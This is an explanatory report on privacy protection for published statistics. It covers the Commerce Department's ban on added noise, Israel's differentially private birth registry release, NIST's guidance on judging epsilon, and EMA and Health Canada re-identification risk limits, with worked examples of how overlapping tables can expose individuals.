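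There is no public proof that these groups caused the order. Bureau officials denied that it had political objectives and, according to Jarosz and colleagues, said that OMB had repeatedly raised concerns about noise. Jarosz and colleagues also point to leaked plans for the 2030 census that cite the order as a reason to drop questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the main form. They regard that reason as a pretext.

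### The case for the order

The department's own argument is separate from any claims about seats or citizenship. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, said that "indiscriminate" noise, used even where no law required it, had undermined confidence in the statistics, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR story. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told a meeting of statisticians in Boston on 2 August that the Bureau would now publish "more or less what it's collected". Officials at the meeting also argued that noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users.

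Coarsening or suppressing figures has an advantage over adding noise, because readers can see a range or a blank and allow for it. The Data Foundation, a non-partisan group that takes no position on the order, notes in *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that a coarsened figure is true but less detailed, and a suppressed one is absent. In the 2020 census tables, which contain added noise, readers cannot tell whether the two residents reported for a block exist.

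Supporters also have a good argument about who should decide. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the Boston session, called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, said from the floor that ε was "one of those masked decisions" that look technical but are really about policy. The way the Bureau arrived at an ε of 19.61 supports this.

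The argument from accuracy is weaker. The Association of Public Data Users contends in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. For a single count, rounding to the nearest 10 produces an average error of 2.5, while Laplace noise at ε = 1 produces an average error of 1. However, rounding error never exceeds 5, while noise occasionally produces a much larger error. Noise also compares less favourably when thousands of counts have to share one privacy budget. Neither method is always more accurate, which is a reason to compare them product by product rather than ban one. Jarosz and colleagues say that the officials in Boston offered anecdotes but no research, and when NPR asked Eichamer for examples of indiscriminate noise, she gave none.

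Many critics in Boston accepted that officials may put accuracy first, but objected that the order also specifies the technique, which they think is a job for statisticians. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, add that federal regulations make statistical agencies responsible for choosing their own methods of protection. If they are right, opponents could cite the order's own clause against it, since that clause makes the order subject to regulations as well as statutes. The Data Foundation finds the legal boundary between policy and method ambiguous.

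### How two harmless tables can expose one person

Without noise, the Bureau has to stop readers from subtracting one table from another, as the attacker did with Mr X's clinic. Grouping people is not enough to prevent this. Suppose a town with 166 adults appears in two tables about disability. Table A splits the adults at age 65, and Table B splits them at 62, the earliest age at which most Americans can claim a state retirement pension.

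| Table | Age group | Adults | With a disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18–64 | 120 | 14 |
| A | 65 and over | 46 | 19 |
| B | 18–61 | 119 | 13 |
| B | 62 and over | 47 | 20 |
| First row minus third | 62–64 | 1 | 1 |

No published count is below 13, so both tables would pass a rule requiring at least ten people in every cell. But the last row, which anyone can calculate, shows that the town has only one resident aged 62 to 64, who has a disability. A neighbour who knows a 63-year-old in the town can therefore learn that this person has a disability.

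If the agency withholds only the 13, a reader can recover it, because Table A shows 14 + 19 = 33 adults with a disability, and 33 − 20 = 13. The agency therefore has to withhold the 20 as well. If it also publishes Table B for the whole county and for each of the other towns, a reader can subtract those towns from the county and recover both figures, so the agency has to withhold the same two figures for a second town. That town must have at least one resident aged 62 to 64 without a disability, or the reader can still work out the answer.

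Protecting one person's answer in one pair of tables therefore takes four blanks. Quinterno, in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, a guide from North Carolina's state budget office, warns that such extra blanks can spread from table to table. The agency can avoid them by using the same age groups in both tables, but then the tables would not show how many people aged 62 and over have a disability.

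Rounding to the nearest 5 would hide the difference here, since 14 and 13 both become 15. It would fail if the counts were 13 and 12, which become 15 and 10. Someone who knew that only one person separated the two groups could then tell that this person had a disability. An agency that relies on coarsening and suppression has to check each table against all the others, including those it published years ago. With differential privacy, the privacy losses from tables A and B add up to a known total however the tables overlap, but every figure is slightly wrong.

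### Late and less detailed data

The American Community Survey was the first major survey the order disrupted. It is the only source of local figures on most of its 40 or so topics, such as income, housing costs and health insurance. Its one-year results usually appear in September. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not yet give a date for the 2025 results, because it was still looking for a way to publish them that complied with the order.

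Statistical associations had objected from the start. In June five organisations of population researchers and data users warned that the order would mean less privacy, less usable data, or both (Population Association of America, *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, 2026). The delay brought in a wider group. On 4 September The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask for the survey's timely release. Its signatories included the American Statistical Association, the National Association of Counties and the National Association of Home Builders. Brookings' *What’s the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren also wrote to the agencies to ask whether they had enough technical evidence for the policy and had consulted enough experts.

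The Bureau published the one-year results on 29 October. According to the Census Bureau's *Updates* (2026), they cover counties and towns with at least 65,000 people, the usual threshold, with simplified tables for areas of at least 20,000. The worst fears about this release therefore did not come true, though privacy is relatively easy to protect in areas of that size.

The survey's five-year results are a harder case, because they cover neighbourhoods of a few thousand people or fewer. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards publishing the next set in January 2027. The previous set also came out in January, so this is not clearly a delay. The new set will combine four years of data protected in the old way with one year protected under the order. The Bureau does not expect a fully compliant set until the one for 2029.

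Accounts of the Boston session differ on how much data will disappear. Hart, who attended, reports that officials said they would not discontinue any products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, working from attendees' notes, reports that officials confirmed the loss of entire data sets. Both accounts agree that figures for small places and small groups will suffer. One official, unnamed in the notes, said that small groups were also "historically the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance". That is a fair point about noise, but suppression does not help these groups either.

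An older simulation suggests how large the losses could be. The economist Lars Vilhuber helped create the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which describe local jobs and hiring. His team considered protecting them by suppression and found in a simulation that only about 10% of the published data would have survived. The Bureau will keep adding noise to these and related figures because its data-sharing agreements with 12 states require it, and will stop once it has renegotiated them.

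On the 2030 census, the officials cautioned that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no counts of people of voting age, and block data only for some areas. Abowd told NPR that most people who draw district maps would probably find a coarsened file unusable. The Bureau plans to publish demonstration data in 2027 and use the responses to make its decisions in 2028. A new administration could revoke the order before the census.

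Desfontaines predicts in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or very unsafe. That seems too strong for national and state figures, and for the many economic indicators that the Bureau already protects by suppression. The prediction is plausible for census blocks, since the reconstruction of the 2010 records shows what detailed tables reveal about individuals.

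### A permitted method with no required level of protection

The order does not specify how much protection an agency must provide. It sets no minimum group size, no maximum chance of identification and no value of ε. It notes that the confidentiality statutes for the two agencies differ in the "precise level of protection required", but does not specify either level. Cook said the Bureau still interprets Title 13 as forbidding any publication from which someone could reconstruct and identify records. Officials said they would decide case by case how much risk to accept.

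The order regulates only the method, so it treats very different releases alike. It prohibits a count with Laplace noise at ε = 0.01, where the typical error is above 100, and one at ε = 1,000, where rounding to a whole number would practically always give the true count. Grouping people by block and age is a form of coarsening, which is on the order's list of allowed methods, so only Title 13 prevents the Bureau from republishing the 2010 census tables with the swapping removed.

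A cap on ε would instead fix a level of protection and let the agency choose any method that meets it. It would also give outsiders a number to dispute, as they did with 19.61. Coarsened tables come with no such number, so the agency has to estimate the risk by attacking its own tables, as Abowd and colleagues did. As of August, according to Hart, the Bureau had not settled how to measure that risk. In the Evidence Act, Congress told OMB to write standards for grading how sensitive each data product is, with public assessments of the risk of each release. OMB had not issued those standards as of July 2026.

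## Israel's birth registry: a ministry approves a differentially private release

In February 2024 Israel's Ministry of Health published a table of births in the country in 2014, with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 9.98. The procedure could only release a table that passed a list of accuracy tests, whereas the Census Bureau had raised ε until its errors were small enough. Hod and Canetti (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, describe how they designed the release with people inside and outside the ministry.

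### What the ministry and its partners asked for

The registry is useful to demographers, medical researchers and policymakers, but it holds sensitive facts about mothers and newborns. Hod and Canetti (2023), in *Designing the Pilot Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, a conference talk, list four requirements that they and the stakeholders had to reconcile:

1. The release should be an ordinary table with one row per birth, so that researchers could use their usual software.
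2. Statistical analyses of the table should give nearly the same results as analyses of the registry.
3. Each released record should be faithful to a real one.
4. The release should have a rigorous privacy guarantee and also match what the stakeholders themselves understood by privacy.

Faithfulness is hard to combine with differential privacy. If the ministry promised that every released row copied a real birth, a row showing a 46-year-old mother and a very premature baby would prove that such a birth took place, and a neighbour might know whose it was. Differential privacy rules out such a promise, because the same row must be almost as likely to appear without that mother's data. Hod and Canetti therefore used a looser test, which pairs each released record with a different real one and requires all but a small share of the pairs to be similar enough.

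The fourth requirement has two parts because a guarantee about a procedure may not reassure someone looking at its output. A synthetic row can match a real mother's details by chance. The guarantee allows this, but the mother might still think the ministry had published her record.

The project turned the requirements into eight acceptance criteria, each with a threshold. The criteria covered the accuracy of statistics, the faithfulness of records and the privacy that stakeholders expected.

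### From the registry to synthetic records

The team first reduced the data to six columns: the month of birth, the mother's age, the number of children she had borne, the length of the pregnancy, and the baby's sex and weight. It also coarsened the data by grouping values into ranges. Six columns with ten categories each allow a million combinations, about six for each of the 165,915 records. With twenty such columns, nearly every record would be unique, and the noise would hide most of the patterns.

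The team then used PrivBayes, an established method for producing synthetic data, which works in three steps:

1. The program chooses which columns to model together. It might link birth weight to the length of the pregnancy and the baby's sex, for example. It favours strong relationships but chooses partly at random, because an exact choice would depend too closely on the confidential records.
2. It counts the records in each combination of the linked columns, adds Laplace noise, sets negative counts to zero and converts the results into probabilities.
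3. It draws artificial records from these probabilities one column at a time, for instance a length of pregnancy and then a weight typical of that length.

The third step uses no privacy budget because it relies only on noisy figures. As with the clinic's counts, the noise hardly affects common combinations but can be larger than the true counts of rare ones. The program also introduces error by discarding any relationship it does not model. If it links birth weight to the length of the pregnancy but not to the month of birth, a seasonal pattern in weight may disappear from the synthetic data.

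The results also depend on settings such as how many columns the program may link. *Synthflow*, the project's published software, can list the possible configurations for a given ε, generate data with them and evaluate the output. The team also relied on similar data that was already public, which uses none of the privacy budget.

### Paying for the tests

A test compares the synthetic table with the real registry, so its result can leak information about real people. If the ministry generated a hundred tables and published the one closest to the registry, the choice would depend on the confidential records even if each table was differentially private. Hod and Canetti included this privacy loss in the ε they reported, though many projects leave it out.

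Each attempt used ε = 4 to generate a table and ε = 0.99 to run eight tests with noise, for a total of 4.99. An equal split would give each test about 0.12. For a test that counts records, such as the number of failed pairs, the noise would then have a standard deviation of about 11 records out of 165,915. The tests could therefore be quite precise even with a small ε.

Under the simple addition rule, ten attempts would cost 49.9. The project avoided this with a method that Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar published in 2019. In its simplest form, the program makes attempts until one passes, publishes only that table, and keeps the number of failures secret. The probability that it publishes a particular table y is then

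Pr[publish y] = Pr[an attempt produces y and passes] / Pr[an attempt passes]

One person's data can change the top of this fraction by a factor of at most e^4.99, and the bottom by at most the same factor. In the worst case one rises while the other falls, so the whole fraction changes by at most e^4.99 × e^4.99 = e^9.98. This gives the published figure:

ε = 2 × (4 + 0.99) = 9.98

The total is the same for two attempts and for two thousand. The number of failures must stay secret, because a person's data could slightly change the chance of failing each time, and those changes would add up over a long run of failures. The guarantee is also pure, meaning that δ = 0.

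More than half of the final ε comes from testing and choosing a table, and a rule that capped ε at 5 would have prohibited the release. The ministry could have complied by generating a single table at ε = 4 and publishing it untested. It could also have tested the table and left the privacy loss from testing out of the total, which would be hard for an outsider to detect. A cap on ε can therefore discourage the checks a regulator would want, unless the rule also specifies how to account for their privacy loss.

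### Why the total stayed below 10

An ε of 9.98 allows one person's data to multiply an attacker's odds by about 21,600. An attacker who initially thought some fact about a mother had a 1% chance of being true could end up 99.5% sure of it. With a single attempt at an ε of 4.99, the attacker could end up 60% sure.

The real risk is probably much lower. The factor of two assumes that one record can greatly change the chance that a table passes the tests, which one record among 165,915 births will hardly ever do. The ε of 4 for generating the table is also spread over several noisy steps, as the census budget was.

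Hod and Canetti kept total ε under 10, using as their benchmark a list of real deployments on *Ted is writing things*, the blog of the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines. That list is a poor guide to how much protection people need, because its entries are not comparable. One system on it uses ε = 10 to collect single words, with noise added before the data leave the user's device. According to the list, this is equivalent to ε = 0.32, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, for the combined data.

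The privacy unit also affects how ε values compare. Google's dataset on searches for medical symptoms has an ε of 1.68, against 9.98 for the Israeli release, but it protects only one user's activity on one day. For someone who searched every day for a year, adding the daily values gives a bound of 613. The Israeli figure covers a birth's entire record, so it may be the stronger guarantee.

*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) proposes a more systematic comparison. It describes 21 deployments in a common format, and the 16 practitioners interviewed for the study were enthusiastic about it. The format would help a ministry avoid comparing a daily ε with a lifetime one, but it would not show whether the earlier values were safe. If each agency justifies its ε by pointing to the others, the usual value can drift upwards without anyone examining the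 risk.

The expert panel behind *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) was more sceptical, concluding that an ε for synthetic data is interpretable only when it is close to zero. The panel included Muralidhar and Francis, two critics of the Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 tables. It recommended measuring how well an attacker could tell whether a person was in the data, or infer a sensitive fact about them. It also advised against treating a lack of similarity between synthetic and real records as evidence of privacy. On this view, an ε of 9.98 gave the ministry little information about the actual risk, and a direct test of these attacks would have been a useful ninth criterion.

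### What the officials could judge and what they took on trust

The acceptance criteria covered questions that an official with no training in cryptography can decide, such as how large an error in a birth statistic is tolerable or whether a synthetic record is similar enough to a real one. The agreed list of outcomes could work as a certificate because any table that met the thresholds was acceptable, whichever settings had produced it. The officials therefore did not need to understand PrivBayes or choose its settings.

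Agreeing the list in advance strengthened the certificate because neither the researchers nor the ministry could later relax the thresholds to suit a disappointing result. It also let the privacy accounting include the tests, since the accounting covers only those that are part of the automated procedure. If an official had compared the output with the registry by eye and asked for another version, that decision would have depended on confidential data in a way that ε did not cover.

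However, the certificate covers only the eight listed criteria, so a researcher has no assurance that the synthetic data preserve relationships outside those criteria.

The officials had much weaker evidence of the release's privacy than of its accuracy. The program measured the accuracy of the table it released, but nobody can measure ε from a table. The officials had to trust that the proof was correct, that the software did what the proof assumed, and that an ε of 9.98 was a reasonable amount of risk. Hod and Canetti acknowledge that nobody formally verified the software or fully audited it, and that it had known weaknesses. They also report errors, discovered after the release, that the approval process had missed.

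One subtle weakness arises because the Laplace mechanism assumes that noise can take any value, but computers store only certain numbers. In a careless program, some noisy results are possible for one true count and impossible for another, so a single result can reveal which count is true, whatever ε the designers intended. This would be harder to exploit in the Israeli release, which contains artificial records and not the noisy counts. *dpmm* (Mahiou, Dizche and colleagues, 2025) offers new implementations of PrivBayes and two similar methods that address known vulnerabilities of this sort, so a ministry starting now would have better tools.

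An audit by simulated attack would have taken a lot of computation at this value of ε. To disprove a claim of 9.98, an attack must report a person as present more than about 21,600 times as often when the person is in the data as when they are not. Even if the attack always detected the person when present, the auditor would have to run the procedure about 65,000 times without the person, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the claim was wrong. A smaller audit could therefore miss a bug that made the guarantee many times weaker than intended.

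The published code lets outsiders look for mistakes in the method. But only someone with access to the registry can run it on the real records, so the public has to take the ministry's word that the table came from this code with the stated settings. An independent body with access could check this, and could also set the criteria for release. In this case, the ministry that wanted to publish the data also helped set those criteria.

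### Extending the pilot

Hod and Canetti presented the release, which covers a single year, as a pilot. Publishing more years would not add to the ε of most children, since each is born only once, but their mothers can appear repeatedly. A mother with one birth in each of three published years could have a combined ε of up to 29.94. Using the same procedure to publish 2014 again with extra columns could raise the total for everyone in that year to 19.96. The ministry would need a limit that applied across releases, which a list of criteria for one table does not provide.

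CTech's *Israel's health ministry plans controversial genetic mega-database* reports that a ministry bill would let the health minister create national registries of socio-demographic and medical data, and that experts consider the bill's safeguards inadequate. If the ministry published synthetic tables from several registries, the privacy losses would also add up for anyone who appeared in more than one.

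Another obstacle is that other datasets may have no public equivalent to prepare with. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025), a follow-up that Hod co-wrote, tries to solve this by having language models write plausible artificial tables from a description of the columns, with no access to real records. These tables were a good substitute for public data in the initial training of a private classifier. They were less useful for choosing the settings of a synthetic data generator, which a ministry would have to do if it repeated the birth release with another registry.

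## NIST's guidelines: judging a guarantee without a fixed limit

The Israeli officials had to trust that an ε of 9.98 was a reasonable amount of risk. In the United States, NIST has published a guide for people in that position. Special Publication 800-226 explains how to judge a claim of differential privacy, but it sets no maximum for ε.

NIST wrote the guide in response to President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which called for guidelines within 365 days on how well differential privacy protects people, including in AI systems. NIST published a draft, meant mainly for other federal agencies, six weeks after the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST published the final text, by Near, Darais and two NIST colleagues, on 6 March. NIST's catalogue entry still describes the work as fulfilling the order.

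The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, now offers advice on evaluating differential privacy but forbids its own statistical agencies to use it in their products.

### What an evaluator has to check

NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify a person in a database protected by its software. To test such a promise, Near and Darais arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, where each level's protection depends on the levels below it.

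| Level | What it covers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ε, δ and the privacy unit | The guarantee covers one purchase, but a customer makes 610 |
| Middle | The algorithms, the software and its security | A programming error makes the noise predictable |
| Bottom | Who has access, whom the system has to trust, and how it collects data | A thief copies the original records |

The draft also describes common mistakes, which it calls privacy hazards, such as comparing two guarantees by ε alone. Suppose two companies sell software for publishing statistics on a million patients, and both advertise ε = 1. The first company's δ is one in a thousand and the second's is one in ten billion. The first guarantee would allow the software to publish each patient's full record with a probability of one in a thousand, exposing about 1,000 people. Under the second, the chance of exposing even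 one patient in this way is about one in 10,000. In the final text, NIST asks organisations to report their original parameters, because converting between versions of differential privacy loses precision.

Another hazard is a side channel, meaning a leak through something other than the published answer. Suppose a hospital lets researchers run their own programs on its records and adds noise to the results. A researcher writes a program that counts patients but pauses for ten seconds if Mr X carries the sickle cell trait. The noise hides Mr X's effect on the count, but the delay reveals his status whatever the value of ε. The hospital can prevent this by making every program take the same time. Near and Darais compare differential privacy to cryptography, which is also easy to get wrong, and recommend using existing software libraries where possible.

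### What the draft and the final text say about ε

The draft and the final text discuss particular values of ε, but they differ on which values give strong protection. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) summarises the final version.

| Value of ε | Draft, December 2023 | Final text, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No separate assessment | Generally strong protection |
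| Up to about 1 | Strong privacy in most cases | Considered reasonable |
| 1 to 20 | Common in practice, but the upper end does not always give meaningful privacy | Common in practice, with the same warning about the upper end |

Near and Darais presented the draft's limit of 1 as "current consensus", while the final text attributes its figures to one study. Gary Howarth, a NIST scientist and co-author of the final text, said that the revisions made the language more precise. They also made the advice more cautious, because readers of the draft could treat ε = 1 as strong protection, while the final text uses that description only for ε = 0.1. An attacker who is 50% confident in a guess can become at most 73% confident at ε = 1, but only 52.5% at ε = 0.1.

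The range from 1 to 20 includes both the Israeli release and the 2020 census tables. It is too wide to help an official choose a value, since a person's participation can multiply an attacker's odds by up to 2.7 at the low end and up to 485 million at the high end. According to the draft, larger values may still protect people in some situations, and how to choose ε is an open research question. Howarth said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

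The final text also encourages organisations to evaluate the risk of the actual release, especially when ε is above 1. A regulator could adopt a threshold like this more easily than a maximum, because releases above it would require more evidence but would not be prohibited. That evidence would still have limits, since NIST notes that an audit cannot prove that a guarantee holds.

Near and Darais call NIST's draft guide a first step towards a standard, which should prescribe parameter settings or other solutions for every hazard. Independent bodies could then certify systems against that standard, so that people who do not understand ε would have a reliable sign of protection.

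### Choosing ε from an attacker's odds

Pathiraja and Reiter offer a method for choosing ε. The data holder first decides how much the release may help an attacker, then converts that decision into a value for ε.

The method compares an attacker's odds that a person has an illness if the person is in the data with the odds if the person is not. The ratio between the two may be above 1 even before the release, because people in a medical study are often more likely to be ill. The data holder sets B, the largest factor by which the release may multiply this ratio. The limit on ε is then

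ε = ½ · ln(B)

The ½ is there because Pathiraja and Reiter compare the data with and without a participant's record. Adding a sick participant's record can multiply the probability of a result by up to e^ε, and adding a healthy participant's can divide it by up to e^ε. The result can therefore be up to e^(2ε) times as likely with a sick participant as with a healthy one. Kifer and colleagues give a limit of e^ε under the other convention, in which one record replaces another.

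Their example is a study of the genetics of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, with 1,095 participants. About half had the disease, compared with 0.125% of the population. An attacker who knows these figures would put a participant's odds of being ill about 800 times higher than those of someone outside the study.

Pathiraja and Reiter suppose that the data holder would let the release multiply this attacker's ratio by 5, since the attacker already believes that participation reveals a lot. This gives ε = 0.805. For an attacker who knows nothing about how common the disease is and starts with a ratio of 1, they suppose that the data holder would tolerate only a doubling, which gives ε = 0.347. The data holder cannot know which attacker it will face, so it uses the smaller value.

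An ε of 0.347 is workable for a single count. The Laplace mechanism would keep the error below 9 people in 95% of cases, which matters little when the true count is about 550. But a genetic study needs counts for many DNA variants. If 100 counts share the privacy budget equally, the 95% error limit for each count rises to about 860 people in a study of 1,095, which makes the results useless. The method shows this conflict between privacy and accuracy but does not resolve it.

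The calculation also works in reverse. A data holder who publishes at ε = 10 accepts a factor of 485 million, which few officials would choose if asked directly. The formula gives only an upper limit, and it assumes that a person's presence tells the attacker nothing about the other people in the data, which is doubtful if the dataset is small or includes relatives.

### Comparing costs and benefits

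An economic approach weighs the harm of privacy loss to the people in the data against the benefit of accuracy to those who use the results. Differential privacy makes the harm easier to calculate because it limits the increase in the probability of any harm that could follow from the release.

Suppose a person who stays out of a study has a 1% chance of losing $10,000 because an insurer refuses to cover them. Their expected loss is $100. If the study publishes its results at ε, joining can raise this loss by at most (e^ε − 1) × $100, which is about $10.50 at ε = 0.1 and $172 at ε = 1. For 1,000 participants, raising ε from 0.1 to 1 could therefore cost up to about $161,000 more. An agency can weigh that cost against the gain in accuracy, since the standard deviation of the error in a count falls from 14 to 1.4.

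This works best when ε is small. At ε = 5, the insurer's refusal could, in the worst case, become more than 99% likely, so the limit rules out almost nothing. Pricing a harm such as the exposure of an abortion or an HIV diagnosis is also much harder than pricing an insurance policy. The people who bear the risk are often not the ones who benefit, and a comparison of totals does not show this.

The Census Bureau used only half of this approach, because it did not estimate what the added risk would cost respondents.

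### Is the choice of ε really a flaw?

Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that ε is hard to set because privacy risk itself depends on context and people judge it badly, so any other rigorous method would face the same problem. Cyffers therefore disagrees with critics, who often treat the lack of an agreed ε as a reason to avoid differential privacy. Cyffers compares ε with accuracy in machine learning, which researchers still measure even though most users cannot say how accurate a system needs to be for a given task.

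Cyffers also argues that complaints about ε can push decision-makers towards less safe methods. Under any alternative, further calculations on published results should therefore not weaken the protection, and it should be possible to add up the privacy losses from several releases. If an alternative fails either condition, its supporters should explain why.

This is a good reply to anyone who would replace a number with none, as the Commerce Department's order does.

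A large ε can also be less alarming than it looks. Cyffers gives the example of randomised response, a survey technique that sometimes reports a false answer. A 1965 version for yes-or-no questions reports the truth 75% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. If the question is which of 3,790 emoji a person used, the same ε means reporting the true one less than 0.1% of the time. Reporting it 75% of the time requires an ε of 9.33.

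However, the example shows why one limit for all uses would work badly. At ε = 9.33, a yes-or-no answer about HIV status would be true 99.99% of the time. A regulator would need separate limits for different kinds of release, or a measure that better reflects what an attacker can do.

Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*. They consider an attacker who tests whether a person is in the data and accepts a fixed rate of false alarms. They find the ε that, with δ = 0, would limit the attacker's success as much as the actual guarantee does. For the 2020 census, this ε is 4.25 if the attacker accepts 1% false alarms and 2.94 at 5%. The reported 19.61 places practically no limit on this attack, so the conversion from ρ had lost most of the protection the Bureau could prove.

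The new figures are easier to interpret but not very reassuring. An ε of 4.25 still lets the attacker detect up to 70% of the people who are present, with a false alarm rate of 1%, or up to 95% with a rate of 5%.

Cyffers is less convincing about the large values of ε that many organisations use. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that the guarantee does not hold in any useful sense when ε is large, so organisations have to test the output afterwards, as they would with other methods. Cyffers's own figures show much lower accuracy at ε = 8. The best image classifiers score around 90% on ImageNet, a standard test, while one trained entirely with differential privacy scored 39.2%. Pilgram and colleagues worry that organisations will use the name "differential privacy" to suggest protection that a large ε does not provide.

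Cyffers also warns against treating ε as a score to minimise, because people find ways to lower it without improving anyone's protection. For instance, a developer may train a model on public images first and count only the later training on private images towards ε. If the two sets overlap, the shared images have no real protection, even though the reported ε is low. A legal maximum would strengthen the incentive to do this, just as it could have tempted the Israeli ministry to leave out the privacy loss from its tests.

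### Twelve experts and a privacy label

If no single value suits every use, rules could at least require organisations to state their parameters clearly. In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked experts what a differential privacy label, modelled on food nutrition labels, should contain. Near, the lead author of the NIST guide, was one of the researchers.

They interviewed 12 experts from 10 organisations between May and August 2024, with an average of 7.5 years of experience with differential privacy. Five had played key roles in US government deployments and six in industry ones. The interviewers first asked which features of a guarantee mattered, without supplying a list, then about normal values and how to present them.

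The experts largely agreed that a label should give ε, δ and the privacy unit. The unit can confuse even specialists. In one case, an unclear description of it led researchers to believe that a guarantee was weaker than the publishers had claimed, and the publishers had to clarify the description.

The experts agreed much less about acceptable values of ε. Their answers ranged from 0.001 to 20. Five of the 12 favoured values of 4 or less, and one said that anything above 10 provided basically no privacy. A limit of 4 would have prohibited both the census tables and the Israeli release at their reported values, though it would still have let an attacker's odds rise 55-fold.

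The study is too small to establish which limit experts favour. The researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts and a specialist mailing list, and many participants had built systems that a strict limit would affect. The spread of answers is still informative because the participants understood the mathematics. They could agree on what an organisation should disclose without agreeing on how much risk was acceptable, so a regulator could require disclosure now and set a limit later.

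### Registers of past choices

Many engineers choose ε by looking at what others have used. In 2019, after interviewing 11 people from seven organisations, Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed an "Epsilon Registry" to make those choices public. Organisations would use it to explain how they had applied differential privacy and why.

Nobody built a registry at first, so people relied on informal lists, such as the one on Desfontaines's blog. In a 2025 NIST draft, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Altman, Ayalde and colleagues report that these limited lists were becoming "the de facto benchmarks" for new systems, and propose that NIST host a fuller registry.

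A working version of such a register already exists. The privacy start-up Oblivious began a prototype in spring 2024 and developed it further with OpenDP, an open-source software project led from Harvard. By December 2025 the register, which OpenDP hosts, had more than 30 entries, according to Altman and colleagues. Each entry describes one deployment in a standard format modelled on the cards that document machine-learning models. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* explains that users can compare deployments and see how choices have changed over time.

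A NIST version of the registry was planned for around August 2026, according to *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026), a slide presentation from February. In March the team was still revising the proposal in response to public comments, according to OpenDP's *References and resources* (2026).

Altman and colleagues suggest that a regulator could ask an organisation why its system lacks protections that similar systems have. The regulator could also avoid demanding a level of privacy that nobody has managed to provide.

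The register's editors will check only that a deployment's entry is complete, not whether its ε is safe. Participation is voluntary, and organisations with weak guarantees have a reason to stay out, so the register could make typical practice look better than it is. A regulator could correct this by making registration compulsory, without having to choose an ε.

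## Health data rules: a 0.09 risk limit and expert certification

Drug regulators in Europe and Canada recommend accepting at most a 0.09 probability that someone could attach the right name to a patient in a published clinical report. This limit is not a value of ε. The main US rule on health data sets no numerical limit and lets a qualified expert decide whether the risk is small enough.

When a company asks the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to approve a drug, it submits reports on its clinical trials. The agency publishes these reports under its Policy 0070 so that outsiders can examine the evidence. They include case narratives, which describe what happened to individual patients who had serious side effects, so companies must anonymise the reports before publication. The agency's guidance (European Medicines Agency, 2016) gives companies two options. They can show that nobody could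 single out a patient, link records about the same patient or infer facts about a patient, or they can carry out a risk assessment. The agency recommends the risk assessment because it thinks a useful report is unlikely to pass all three tests.

### Computing the risk

The company first lists the facts that an attacker could use to recognise someone. A fact belongs on the list if it is stable over time, differs between patients and is something an outsider could know. Age, sex, country and the date of an operation usually qualify, while a laboratory result usually does not.

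The company then groups the patients who share the same values on those facts. An attacker who knows that a target is in a group of k patients has a 1 in k chance of picking the right one, so each member's risk is 1/k. The calculation expresses k-anonymity as a probability. Take an invented trial with 72 patients, where the attacker could know a patient's sex and age:

| Group | Patients | Risk to each |
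|---|---|---|
| Women 50–59 | 18 | 0.06 |
| Women 60–69 | 14 | 0.07 |
| Women 70–79 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Men 50–59 | 16 | 0.06 |
| Men 60–69 | 19 | 0.05 |
| Men 70–79 | 1 | 1.00 |

For a public release, the EMA advises companies to use the maximum risk, which here is 1. If the company merges the two older age bands, the groups contain 18, 18, 16 and 20 patients, and the maximum falls to 1/16, or 0.06. That is below the 0.09 limit, but readers can no longer see whether patients over 70 had more side effects.

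The average risk is the number of groups divided by the number of patients, which is 6/72, or 0.08, in the original table. By this measure, the trial would pass without any changes, even though one man is fully exposed. According to *The Costs of Anonymization*, the average applies to an attacker who does not know who is in the data, and the maximum applies to one who knows that a particular target is in it. A limit of 0.09 means little unless the rule also specifies whether it applies to the average or the maximum.

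### Where 0.09 came from

The 0.09 limit is 1/11 rounded down, which corresponds to a minimum group size of 11. Statistical and health agencies have long refused to publish counts of very small groups. Their minimum was most often 5, but it ranged from 3 to 25, and some US health data programmes used 11. The EMA cited such precedents and a 2015 report by the US Institute of Medicine, and called 0.09 "conservative". It was stricter than most precedents, but some Canadian data holders required groups of at least 20, a risk of 0.05.

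Health Canada began publishing clinical reports in 2019 and encourages the same 0.09 limit. *Public Release of Clinical Information* equates this limit with groups of 11, but 1/11 is 0.0909, so a literal reading would require groups of 12. The legal test in Canada is whether there is a "serious possibility" of identifying someone, a phrase from a 2008 court case, and Health Canada uses 0.09 to quantify that test.

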